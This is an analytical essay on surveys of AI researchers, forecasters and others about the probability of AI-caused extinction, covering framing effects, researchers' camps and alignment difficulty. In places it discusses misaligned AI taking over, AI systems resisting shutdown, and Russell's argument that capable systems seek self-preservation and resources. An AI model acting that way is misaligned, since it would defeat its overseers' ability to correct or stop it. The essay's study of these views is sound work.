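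The form of the answer is a more likely cause. In the five-outcome question, four milder outcomes share a fixed total of 100% with the worst one, whereas the extinction questions mention only the catastrophe. The high answers fit this explanation. Only one person in ten gave at least 25% to an extremely bad outcome of HLMI, but a quarter of those who saw the general extinction question put the probability at 19% or more. The two sets of answers came largely from the same people.

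The questions had the same form in 2022, yet their means were close then, at 14% for the five-outcome question and 15.7% for the general extinction question. Over the next year, the five-outcome mean fell by five points while the extinction mean stayed about the same. The 2022 extinction mean is based on only 149 answers, so a fall of two or three points could have gone unnoticed, but a fall of five probably would not have. The drop in the five-outcome mean is therefore weaker evidence of declining worry among researchers than it seems on its own.

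### Percentages and odds

Ezra Karger and colleagues found a far larger effect among the public. In addition to running a 2022 forecasting tournament in which specialists and superforecasters estimated threats to humanity, they surveyed 912 college graduates. The graduates' median estimates were a 5% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the researchers changed the way they asked. They listed ten events with known odds, including:

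- a fair coin landing on tails (1 in 2);
- a person dying from lightning at some point in their life (1 in 300,000);
- a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million).

They then asked people to give the chance as "1 in X". The median dropped to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The AI estimate was 600,000 times smaller than the earlier 2%, or 1 in 50.

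This is a framing effect in the strict sense, because both surveys asked about the same event. The cause is less clear, because Karger and colleagues added the examples and switched from percentages to odds at the same time. The switch to odds may have some effect on its own. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) cites research in which people perceived a "5% chance" as less risky than "1 in 20". Someone trying to express a slight worry might therefore write 5% in one format and choose much longer odds in the other. The examples could matter more, because they remind people how rare a very unlikely event can be. Comparing four groups, given percentages or odds with or without examples, would separate the two causes.

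The lower answers aren't necessarily better. The median graduate rated extinction from AI by 2100 as a third as likely as a given baby becoming president, perhaps only because the list had pulled the answers down. Avital Morris and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, say that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible but give it too much weight once asked to think about it. The institute planned to test other methods, such as asking whether a risk is higher or lower than the risk of being struck by lightning.

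Grace and colleagues allow that a similar effect might occur among AI researchers, but expect it to be smaller because their respondents know the subject and have quantitative training. Grace gives further reasons in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. One is that a person who believes in a 0.0001% risk, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, should write 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see why they would write 5%. But the graduates did give 5% for extinction from any cause, and people from the same sample later gave odds of 1 in 15 million. Whichever answer was closer to the graduates' real opinion, a median of 5% evidently doesn't rule out tiny answers in another format.

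Grace's point about the high answers is stronger. If 5% meant a fraction of 1%, it is unclear what 10% or 50% would mean. Many respondents gave such answers, and it would be strange if they all meant a minuscule risk. This makes it implausible that the whole distribution would shrink by a factor of 600,000. The point applies less to people who answered between 1% and 5%, whose answers partly determine the median.

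Grace also notes that respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher answers than the rest. If people who thought more about the risk tended to conclude that 5% was far too high, these respondents should have given lower answers. But worried people have more reason to think about the subject, so the comparison can't show how more thought would change everyone else's answers.

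The respondents most likely to be affected by wording are those who had thought about the topic "very little" or "a little". Their median across the extinction questions was also 5%, which AI Impacts uses to show that the headline figure doesn't come from people already very worried about AI. That is a good argument against one kind of bias, but like the college graduates, people who have discussed a topic a few times at most are unlikely to have a settled number in mind.

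Specialists' answers seem less affected by question format. The 2020 survey of safety and governance researchers offered options as low as 0.0001%, and the median was still 10%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters in the tournament barely changed each other's views in four months of discussion. This suggests that considered views are hard to shift, although people who resist an argument may still be swayed by a change of format.

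Some of the effect probably applies to machine learning authors too. A version of the question with odds and examples could plausibly bring their median below 1% and still leave many answers above 10%. AI Impacts could test this by giving that version to a random quarter of its next sample.

### Asking what worries people most

O'Donovan and colleagues received 3,718 written answers to their open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and published the results in March 2026. One researcher drew up categories from a tenth of the answers. After refining these with the team, they sorted all the answers by hand, placing each in up to three categories.

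| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise that only 3% of researchers named existential risk. They see this as a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative dangers and as a sign that researchers mostly regard AI as a normal technology.

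This is consistent with the AI Impacts surveys, in which about half the respondents gave at least a 5% chance to something like extinction, because people can give extinction that chance and still worry more about something else. If a hundred researchers all saw a 5% chance of extinction from AI but worried most about fake news, the median answer to the extinction question would be 5%, and nobody would name existential risk in answer to the open question.

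The open question also makes every share look small, because each person names one thing and the answers fall into about fifty categories. Even the most common worry reached only 10.6%. Some answers about long-term danger are counted under alignment or disempowerment. Adding these two categories to existential risk gives up to 8.4%, or less if some answers belong to more than one category. Not all of these answers concern extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues' example for alignment is about using AI for important decisions without knowing whether it serves our interests.

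People answering the open question could also consider any kind of AI, not just HLMI. In the open survey, 5% of those who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. The second group was much more likely to name hype.

In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the same pool of respondents gave a median risk estimate of 5% and ranked false information first among their concerns. This is the best evidence that the two results are compatible.

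thezvi found the combination absurd, since anyone who sees a 10% chance of extinction ought to be extremely concerned about it. One suggested explanation was that respondents think about HLMI when they estimate the chance of extinction but about present-day AI when they say what concerns them. If so, many researchers who answer 5% may rarely think about the risk until a survey asks. The 3% then shows how seldom extinction is uppermost in researchers' minds, which the probability questions can't reveal. It doesn't show that the other 97% think the chance is negligible.

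### Objections from invited researchers

Some researchers object to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He particularly objected to being asked to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher expects, and thought that almost any answer to such a question could be used to support alarming conclusions. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully.

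Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey but regretted it. He complained that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen or what the AI would be capable of. In his view, such vague ideas distract from more urgent problems that AI is already causing.

Grace told the magazine that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. The later reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that respondents saw four differently worded questions about outcomes like extinction (the five-outcome question and the three extinction versions), and that the 2023 medians were 5%, 5%, 5% and 10%. Grace concludes that the finding of a median of at least 5% is robust. The *FAQ* also says that half the respondents answered questions about everyday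 risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

This answers Dietterich's point about HLMI, because respondents didn't have to assume it in the extinction questions, and the medians were no lower than that of the five-outcome question. It also answers part of van Erven's point. If vagueness had inflated the answers, more specific versions should have produced much lower ones, but adding a time limit lowered them only slightly, and naming a rough cause raised them. A question about a particular system and chain of events might still give a different result, because "inability to control" covers many possible systems and events.

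The reply is less successful as a defence of the number. The four means range from 9% to 19.4%, so the medians are similar largely because people favour 5% and 10% as answers. Agreement among the questions also can't rule out bias from their shared format, since all four ask for a percentage and none gives examples of rare events.

The similarity is slightly suspicious, because the questions cover different events and respondents who considered each one carefully should have given noticeably different answers to some of them. The medians barely vary with the question, and a narrower event got a higher median than a broader one, which suggests that many people were reporting a general level of unease about AI. Grace also reasons that if the chance of extinction within 100 years is at least 5%, the chance over all time must be at least 5% too. That is sound for a single consistent person, but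 the same reasoning applied to the loss-of-control median would put the general risk at 10% or more, and the people asked about the general risk gave a median of 5%.

Comparing wordings can't show how people arrived at their numbers, so Dietterich's doubt about careful analysis remains. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further, arguing that extinction caused by AI is so unlike anything in the past that past events can't supply the odds, and that there is no established theory to derive them from. On this view, even perfectly consistent answers would lack the justification policymakers need. This objection counts against using the figures as forecasts, but much less against using them as evidence of what researchers believe.

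## Whether the answers divide by camp

Field observes that online arguments about AI risk have turned tribal, with people calling one another "doomers" and "accelerationists". Surveys can help test whether researchers belong to opposing camps or disagree as individuals. If there are camps, answers should cluster around a few values, people who share an employer or a background should give similar answers, and a person's answer to one question should help predict their answers to others.

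The answers show little sign of clustering into camps. In the 2023 ESPAI, individual answers to the five-outcome question changed gradually from extreme optimism to extreme pessimism. In the 2021 survey of specialists, the answers to Q1 had a gap in the middle, but the answers to Q2 did not. Clustering is a weak test for camps, though, because respondents who like round numbers gather at 5%, 10% or 50% whatever they believe. Comparing answers by respondents' employers and related beliefs is more informative.

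### The 2021 answers by employer

Bensinger ran the 2021 survey partly because he suspected that organisations working on AI risk disagreed with one another. He later published means and medians for some groups' answers to Q2, the question about misaligned AI. Group sizes are based on the count of replies, excluding the unaffiliated respondent who gave only ranges.

| Affiliation given | People | Q2 mean | Q2 median |
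|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% |
| None | 16 | 44.6% | 35% |
| Any other organisation | 22 | 27.8% | 26% |
| – OpenAI | 6 | 20.7% | 26% |
| – FHI, Open Philanthropy, CHAI or UC Berkeley | 16 | about 30% | – |

The counts fit the published results, because the first three rows together give the overall mean:

(5 × 80 + 16 × 44.6 + 22 × 27.8) / 43 ≈ 40.1%.

MIRI stands out, as at least one reader had predicted before seeing the results. Its five respondents gave a mean answer of 80% to Q2 and a median of 70%. Since nobody in the survey answered Q2 above 98%, two of the five must have answered about 90% or more and the other three between about 60% and 70%, so even the most distinctive group in the survey had a gap of more than 20 points. High answers also came from outside MIRI. About eleven people answered 63% or more, and at least six of them named another employer or none.

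How much of the disagreement do employers account for? One way to measure this is to replace each person's answer with the mean of their group and see how much variance remains. (The variance is the square of the standard deviation.) With MIRI, OpenAI, the other organisations and the unaffiliated as four groups, the remaining variance is

[5 × (80 − 40.1)² + 6 × (20.7 − 40.1)² + 16 × (30.5 − 40.1)² + 16 × (44.6 − 40.1)²] / 43 ≈ 280.

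The standard deviation of all the answers is at least 25 points, because it can't be smaller than the mean absolute deviation, and at most about 35. The total variance is therefore between 625 and about 1,225. Differences between the four groups account for 23% to 45% of it, and disagreement within groups accounts for the rest.

Some of that share would arise by chance, since four random groups of these sizes would account for about 7% on average. MIRI's five people contribute two-thirds of the variance between groups. Without them, the share falls to between 7% and 18%, compared with about 5% for random groups. Bensinger thought he saw a fair amount of disagreement between organisations even without MIRI, but the numbers only weakly support this.

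The groups are too small for firm conclusions about any employer. If the OpenAI researcher who answered 2% had answered 50%, OpenAI's mean would have been 29%, almost the same as the combined mean for FHI, Open Philanthropy and CHAI. The unaffiliated group may include MIRI staff, and if its high answers came mostly from them, answers differ more by employer than they appear to here.

MIRI staff therefore look like a camp, at least on this question. They may agree because MIRI hires people who already think the risk is high, or because colleagues persuade one another. Their answers to Q2 don't show whether they disagree with other specialists about the difficulty of alignment or about something else.

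### Camps over the cause of a catastrophe

The 2020 survey asked specialists which of six scenarios had caused an imagined AI catastrophe. One way to judge how polarised they were is to compare the spread of their answers with the benchmark of six equal camps, each putting 100% on its own scenario. For any one scenario, a sixth of respondents would then answer 100% and the rest 0%, which gives a mean of 16.7%. The people who answered 100% are 83.3 points from the mean, and everyone else is 16.7 points from it, so the mean absolute deviation is

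(1/6 × 83.3) + (5/6 × 16.7) ≈ 28 points.

The actual mean absolute deviations were between 9 and 18 points, so the field was much less divided than that. But less extreme camps could produce deviations in this range. If each camp gave 56% to its favourite scenario and about 9% to each of the others, the mean absolute deviation would be 13 points, the same as for the "Superintelligence" scenario.

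The interquartile range distinguishes these possibilities better. If there were six equal camps, mild or extreme, five-sixths of respondents would give the same low answer for any one scenario, and the interquartile range would be zero. In the survey, it was between 15 and 31 percentage points for every scenario, and for "Superintelligence" it ran from 5% to 20%. A camp larger than a quarter of the sample could widen the range for its own scenario, but there can't be six camps of that size. Much of the spread must therefore come from people who disagreed about scenarios other than their favourites.

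When Bensinger asked whether answers to the different scenarios were correlated, the researchers replied that they had found only weak correlations. This is little evidence for or against six separate camps, each favoring a different scenario. Each person's answers add up to 100%, so a high answer to one scenario leaves less for the rest, but even six equal camps would produce a correlation of only −0.2 between any two scenarios.

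Weak correlations count against two broader camps, one worried about misaligned AI and the other about human misuse and war. If those camps existed, people who gave a high probability to one of the three misalignment scenarios would usually have given high probabilities to the other two. The correlations might have been stronger if the researchers hadn't told respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

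### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field looked for camps more directly by asking about beliefs that might lie behind people's risk estimates. About 10% of the 1,090 people invited took part. They rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field used a language model to pick out the main objections in 42 interviews with AI experts about existential risk, then reworded the nine most common as the survey's statements.

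Field concluded that experts cluster into two viewpoints. The "controllable tool" view is that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, people can switch them off, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The "uncontrollable agent" view is that sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. People who agreed with one of the "tool" statements tended to agree with the others and to want AGI sooner. Those who wanted AGI "soon" gave the statement about turning AI off an average rating of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted AGI built.

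*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites this survey as identifying "two polarized camps", but the evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. Field drew a link between two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. At that minimum, one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variance in the other. Two camps would also require most people to be near one extreme or the other. Even strong correlations wouldn't show this, because they would also appear if people were spread evenly between the extremes.

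Many respondents did not fit into one camp. While 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. The statements are compatible, since someone can think that the warnings are exaggerated and that the problem still deserves attention.

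Answers also varied by profession, though less neatly than the two viewpoints might suggest.

| Statement (average rating from 1 to 5) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
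| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

Safety researchers disagreed strongly with the first two statements, while academics and people in industry were close to neutral on average. The three groups hardly differed on self-preservation, which is central to the "agent" view. Safety researchers were also much more likely to think that existing methods could lead to AGI, so part of their concern may come from expecting more of the technology.

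Every average for safety researchers is a whole number of sevenths (1.57 is 11/7, for example), so these averages probably come from seven people. Profession accounts for roughly 19% of the variance in whether people thought the risks overstated, calculated by the same method as for the 2021 survey. Nearly all of that comes from the safety researchers. The difference between academics and people in industry accounts for only about 1%.

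### Does study cause concern, or concern study?

Respondents who knew less about AI safety tended to be less worried. Those more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Among respondents who knew scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans) well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of other respondents.

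Safety researchers account for only part of this difference. About 25 people knew the concept that well, and roughly four of them thought we could always turn AI off. The seven safety researchers' average of 1.29 is too low for any of them to have agreed, so removing all seven from the group would raise the 15% to only a little over 20%.

The 2023 ESPAI found a similar pattern in a much larger sample. On the extinction questions, Grace and colleagues report a median of 9% for people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject and 5% for those who had thought about it little or very little. Respondents' preference for round numbers probably exaggerates this gap, as it does the gap between the general and loss-of-control versions.

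On the five-outcome question, both groups gave a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, but those who had thought more gave a higher median for an extremely good one (15%, compared with 10%). They were more worried than the other group only on the extinction questions.

Another table in the same paper shows a far larger difference: 71% of people who had thought more put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. These figures can't be right, because a group in which 71% answered above 10% couldn't have a median of 5%. Only 38% of all respondents answered 10% or more, so the figures would also leave fewer than 30 answers above 10% among the roughly 1,000 respondents who had thought a moderate amount.

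Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes from unfamiliarity with the research. If so, studying the subject should make people more concerned. But concern can also lead people to study the subject, as Grace and colleagues warn about their own result. A survey taken at one point in time can't separate the two explanations, so the best evidence comes from tracking whether people's concern changes as they learn more.

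Field gave respondents one of four short readings at random and asked for their ratings again. Three were warnings about advanced technology, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Field takes this as a sign that the two worldviews are robust. But a five-minute reading may just have a small effect that the sample was too small to detect. Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 per reading.

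A public lecture had a clearer effect. In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. The two published a survey of the audience as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, 29 raised their estimate of the risk, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

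Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who said they had previously heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered theirs and none raised them. Hearing the case for concern can apparently make people more concerned, at least in the short term. But there was no comparison group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

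The answers from before the talk, however, suggest that study is not the main cause of concern. If it were, people who had read a great deal should have arrived with higher estimates than newcomers, but there was no significant relationship between reading and estimates. The test is imperfect, because newcomers who choose to attend a lecture with that title are probably more worried than most newcomers.

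Better evidence comes from people who studied the subject for some other reason. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters spent months on AI and other threats, with prizes for accuracy. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged the teams so that each group heard the other's arguments before forecasting again. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was still only 0.38%.

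Learning the arguments therefore doesn't reliably lead people to high estimates. It probably has some effect on newcomers, especially when an advocate presents them, but most of the difference between specialists and other people more likely comes from who chooses to specialise. However, superforecasters are an unusual group, and their success at short-term questions may have made them especially reluctant to predict anything without precedent. A stronger test would be to pay a random half of a group of machine learning researchers to study the arguments on both sides for several weeks, then compare their estimates with the other half's a year later.

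### Comparing whole populations

The populations in the table differ far more than the professions in Field's survey.

| Population | Year | Event in question | People | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 88 | 0.38% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2022 | Same | 59, including the AI experts | 2% |
| AI experts | 2022 | Same | See above | 3% |
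| General existential risk experts | 2022 | Same | 15 | 4.75% |
| AI authors | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI, at any time | 1,321 | 5% |
| AI safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 59 | 25% |
| Harvard audience, before the talk | 2026 | As for AI authors, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | 89 | 40–60% |

The first four rows come from the tournament. Its organisers hoped that the groups would converge on good forecasts, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they didn't. The groups also differed on the probability of extinction from all causes by 2100, for which *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians of 6% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters.

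Some of the differences are uncertain because the groups were small. According to Grace and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median on AI is 0.10% to 0.75%, which overlaps with the AI experts' interval of 0.49% to 10%. The interval for general existential risk experts, 1.9% to 14%, is entirely above that of the superforecasters, so this difference is more secure.

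In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, followed up with a smaller project on the reasons for the disagreement. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, it recruited eleven "AI skeptics" and eleven "AI concerned" participants. It chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between the two groups can't show that the wider field has two camps. Two of the skeptics were domain experts, so expertise alone didn't determine which side a person was on.

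The 59 safety leaders attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who lead work on existential risk. They answered in February and agreed to have their answers published. Their estimates averaged 34% and ranged from 5% to 95%. The most common answers were in the twenties, but nine people (15%) answered 70% or more.

Several readers objected to treating this as the view of AI safety leaders as a whole. One complained of an echo chamber, in which organisers invite people who broadly agree, have them read memos by prominent members of the same circle, poll them, and report agreement among leaders. The same reader guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had decided which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading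 them. Another critic said the survey might underrepresent several groups, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine learning researchers. A third pointed out that people who expect AGI to be far off, or who work on present-day harms, were unlikely to attend such a summit.

These objections are good reasons not to treat 25% as the opinion of everyone who works on AI safety. The question's wording is another reason, because it didn't mention AI. One respondent was thinking mainly of dangers such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation, and others would not count a loss of human control as disempowerment if human values still shaped the future.

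In the survey, people who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more of the field's resources on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. People who gave earlier dates for AGI also tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), with dates accounting for only about 6% of the variance in those estimates.

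The Harvard audience gave the highest estimates in the table, although only ten of the 89 called themselves experts. The question may have raised the answers by assuming that companies would face little outside interference and by offering seven ranges to choose from, with 40–60% in the middle. But the audience's median was around ten times that of AI authors, and much of that gap is probably due to who attended. High estimates seem to be more closely associated with an interest in the danger than with technical knowledge.

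### Disagreement within groups

The safety leaders' estimates had a standard deviation of 24 points, compared with 23 points for the 1,321 AI authors who answered the general extinction question in 2023. The safety leaders, whom critics accused of thinking alike, therefore disagreed with one another about as much as authors from across machine learning did.

Suppose a survey included equal numbers of both groups, with the means and standard deviations they actually had. Each group's mean (34.1% and 16.2%) would be about 9 points from the combined mean, so the variance between groups would be 9² ≈ 80. The average variance within them would be (24.2² + 23²)/2 ≈ 557. The difference between the groups would account for

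80 / (80 + 557) ≈ 13%

of the total, and the other 87% would be disagreement within them. Unequal numbers would make the share between groups smaller still. This is a rough comparison, since the questions differed and the surveys were more than two years apart.

Variance in percentage points depends mostly on the high answers. The difference between 0.38% and 4.75% barely affects it, though the second is more than twelve times the first, and someone deciding whether the risk deserves attention may care more about that ratio. But the ratios between individuals' answers are also enormous. The middle 90% of the tournament participants' estimates for AI, excluding seven answers of exactly zero, ran from about one in a million to 37%, a ratio of roughly 400,000.

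AI systems give much more uniform answers than AI researchers do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the general extinction question. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a range of about 12 points. Among AI researchers, even the middle half of answers covered 19 points. The models probably agree partly because they were trained on much the same text.

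Most of the variation in individuals' answers is within groups. Differences between groups account for about 13% of the variation among AI authors and safety leaders, roughly 19% among the professions in Field's survey, and 23% to 45% among employers in the 2021 survey, where MIRI accounted for most of the between-group share. A sensible guess at someone's estimate would be about 18 points higher if they lead work on AI safety than if they publish machine learning papers, but it would still typically be wrong by about 20 points.

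## What a probability of catastrophe says about the difficulty of alignment

A researcher's risk estimate, even if known exactly, is weak evidence of how hard they think alignment is, because it also depends on other beliefs. Surveys have rarely asked about difficulty directly.

### From difficulty to catastrophe

For misaligned AI to cause a catastrophe, someone first has to build highly capable AI. Alignment then has to fail, either because researchers don't find a solution in time or because developers don't use the one they have. Finally, the failure has to do permanent damage, not damage that people can repair. Four probabilities describe these steps:

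- p is the probability that someone builds highly capable AI.
- f is the probability that, if they do, researchers don't find a solution in time.
- n is the probability that developers don't use a solution if researchers do find one.
- k is the probability that a failure of alignment becomes a permanent catastrophe.

A consistent person's estimate of the risk from misaligned AI is then

p × (f + (1 − f) × n) × k.

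The part in brackets is the probability that alignment fails for either reason. Carlsmith reached his 5% in a similar way, by multiplying the probabilities of a chain of premises.

A belief about how difficult alignment is mainly affects f. It can also affect n, since developers are more likely to skip a solution that is expensive or makes their systems less capable. The other two probabilities depend on other factors, such as how well societies recover from accidents.

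The five-outcome question has respondents assume HLMI, which sets p to 1, while the extinction questions leave every step to them. Respondents also disagree about how quickly AI would go from matching people to far surpassing them, which affects k because a very fast change may leave no time to correct a failure. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked how likely AI was to far surpass people within two years of HLMI. The median answer was 10%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%.

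### Two people who say 20%

Suppose Ana and Ben are both certain that someone will build highly capable AI, and both put the risk at 20%.

| | Alignment fails | A failure becomes a catastrophe | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Ben | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Ana expects alignment to fail but thinks people will probably be able to repair the damage, while Ben expects alignment to succeed but thinks a failure would probably be final. If they both learned that alignment had failed, Ana's estimate of the probability of catastrophe would rise to 25% and Ben's to 80%.

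Ana and Ben should also value alignment research differently. A project that made alignment failure ten percentage points less likely would lower Ana's probability of catastrophe by 2.5 points and Ben's by 8. Ben therefore has more reason to fund it, even though he, unlike Ana, expects alignment to succeed.

Ana's 0.8 doesn't even show that she thinks the technical problem is hard. She might give only a 0.2 chance that researchers miss the solution, but a 0.75 chance that developers ignore it if it's found. Alignment then fails with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8. Some specialists do worry about whether developers would use a solution. In the comments in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, one person who gave 10% to Q1 and 12% to Q2 thought that the people who build AGI might not follow the technical research. Another, who answered 20% and 50%, attributed the gap to the importance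 of deployment work, which they didn't count as technical research.

Ana and Ben could agree completely about how difficult alignment is and still give different probabilities of failure, only because they disagree about how much time researchers have. Suppose both think that alignment needs between 0 and 40 more years of research, with every length equally likely, and that developers will use any solution. If Ana expects highly capable AI in 8 years, she should put the chance of failure at 32/40 = 0.8. If Ben expects it in 30 years, he should put it at 10/40 = 0.25.

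### One number, many distributions

Most people are unsure how hard alignment is, so their probability of failure is an average over several possibilities. Suppose that alignment fails with probability 0.02 if it is easy, 0.3 if it is medium and 0.9 if it is hard. Someone who is certain that it is medium should answer 30%. Someone who puts 68% on "easy" and 32% on "hard" should give almost the same answer:

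0.68 × 0.02 + 0.32 × 0.9 ≈ 0.30.

Many other mixtures also produce 30%. A person who starts out certain of "medium" can move 15 points of probability to "easy" for every 7 points they move to "hard" without changing the answer, until nothing is left on "medium".

The person who is certain that alignment is of medium difficulty expects to stay at 30%, whereas the person torn between "easy" and "hard" expects to move to 2% or 90% after learning which is true. They might also disagree about funding. For example, a research programme might lower the chance of failure from 30% to 20% if alignment is medium, but only from 2% to 1% if it is easy and from 90% to 88% if it is hard. The first person should then expect a reduction of ten percentage points, and the second only about 1.3.

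A histogram of survey answers therefore shouldn't be read as a spread over difficulty. Suppose a hundred people all put 68% on "easy" and 32% on "hard", and all thought that any failure would be permanent. The histogram would have a single bar at 30%, which would look like agreement that alignment is moderately hard, though none of them believes that. If they were instead all certain that it is "medium" and disagreed only about whether a failure would be permanent, with values of k from 0.1 to 1, their answers would run from 3% to 30%.

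The share of respondents who give a high probability of catastrophe also doesn't equal the probability that alignment is hard. If 15% of respondents put the probability of catastrophe at 70% or more, the other 85% may still think there is a substantial chance that alignment is very hard.

### Russell's problem

AI Impacts has used one set of questions directly about the difficulty of alignment more than once. Respondents first read an excerpt from Stuart Russell, which AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reprints. Russell is concerned about machines that make very good decisions, whether or not they are conscious. He argues that the goals people give them may not match human values, which are hard to define, and that any sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it complete its task.

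Russell then explains how a badly chosen goal could do damage. When a system controls many variables but its goal depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those variables. A delivery robot rewarded only for speed, for example, has no reason to avoid trampling flower beds. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

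Respondents then said whether the argument points at an important problem. They also said how valuable it is to work on this problem today, and how hard it is, compared with other problems in AI.

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Importance** | | | |
| Among the most important problems in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| Very important | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| Moderately important | 31% | 24% | – |
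| Not important, or not a real problem | 30% | 18% | – |
| **Value of working on it today** | | | |
| More or much more valuable | 8% | 27% | – |
| As valuable | 28% | 33% | – |
| Less or much less valuable | 63% | 40% | – |
| **Difficulty** | | | |
| Much harder | 10% | 26% | 21% |
| Harder | 23% | 31% | 36% |
| As hard | 42% | 29% | – |
| Easier or much easier | 26% | 14% | – |

(For the dashes, Grace and colleagues give the 2023 answers only in a chart.)

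The share of respondents who called the alignment problem harder or much harder than other problems in AI rose from 33% in 2016 to 57% in 2022, and was still 57% in 2023. But the strongest answers became less common between 2022 and 2023, especially "among the most important problems", which fell from 21% to 13%. If these questions had as many respondents as the one on priorities for safety research (263 in 2022 and 1,329 in 2023), that fall is about three times its standard error and unlikely to be due to chance, though the fall in "much harder" could be.

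Researchers' answers about difficulty and risk have not moved together. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9% in 2016, 14% in 2022 and 9% again in 2023. The share who thought alignment was harder than other problems grew from a third in 2016 to more than half in 2022, and didn't change in 2023. Each survey had different respondents, so this comparison is rough.

Comparing individuals' answers would be more reliable. Everyone who answered the Russell questions should also have seen the five-outcome question, and Grace and colleagues have made the anonymised data public, so anyone could check whether people who chose "much harder" gave higher probabilities of disaster than people who chose "easier". A weak correlation would confirm that AI authors' risk estimates are a poor guide to how hard they think alignment is.

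### Hard, but no more valuable to work on now

In 2022, 57% of respondents called Russell's problem harder than other problems, but 73% did not call it more valuable to work on now. If the same people answered both questions, at least 30% called it harder without calling it more valuable to work on now.

The two views are compatible. The value of working on a problem depends on how much progress a year of work brings, as well as on how important the problem is. Progress on a very hard problem may be slow, so someone could rate the work as less valuable because they think the problem is hard. Others may have thought that plenty of good work remains elsewhere in AI. A third of the 2022 respondents rated the problem as valuable as others, so they weren't dismissing it.

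The forecast dates for HLMI don't fit well with another possible explanation, that respondents thought it was too early to work on the problem. The share who thought current work on the problem was more valuable tripled between 2016 and 2022, when the forecast date moved by only one year. Between 2022 and 2023 the date moved 13 years closer, yet Grace and colleagues report the same overall pattern of answers in both years.

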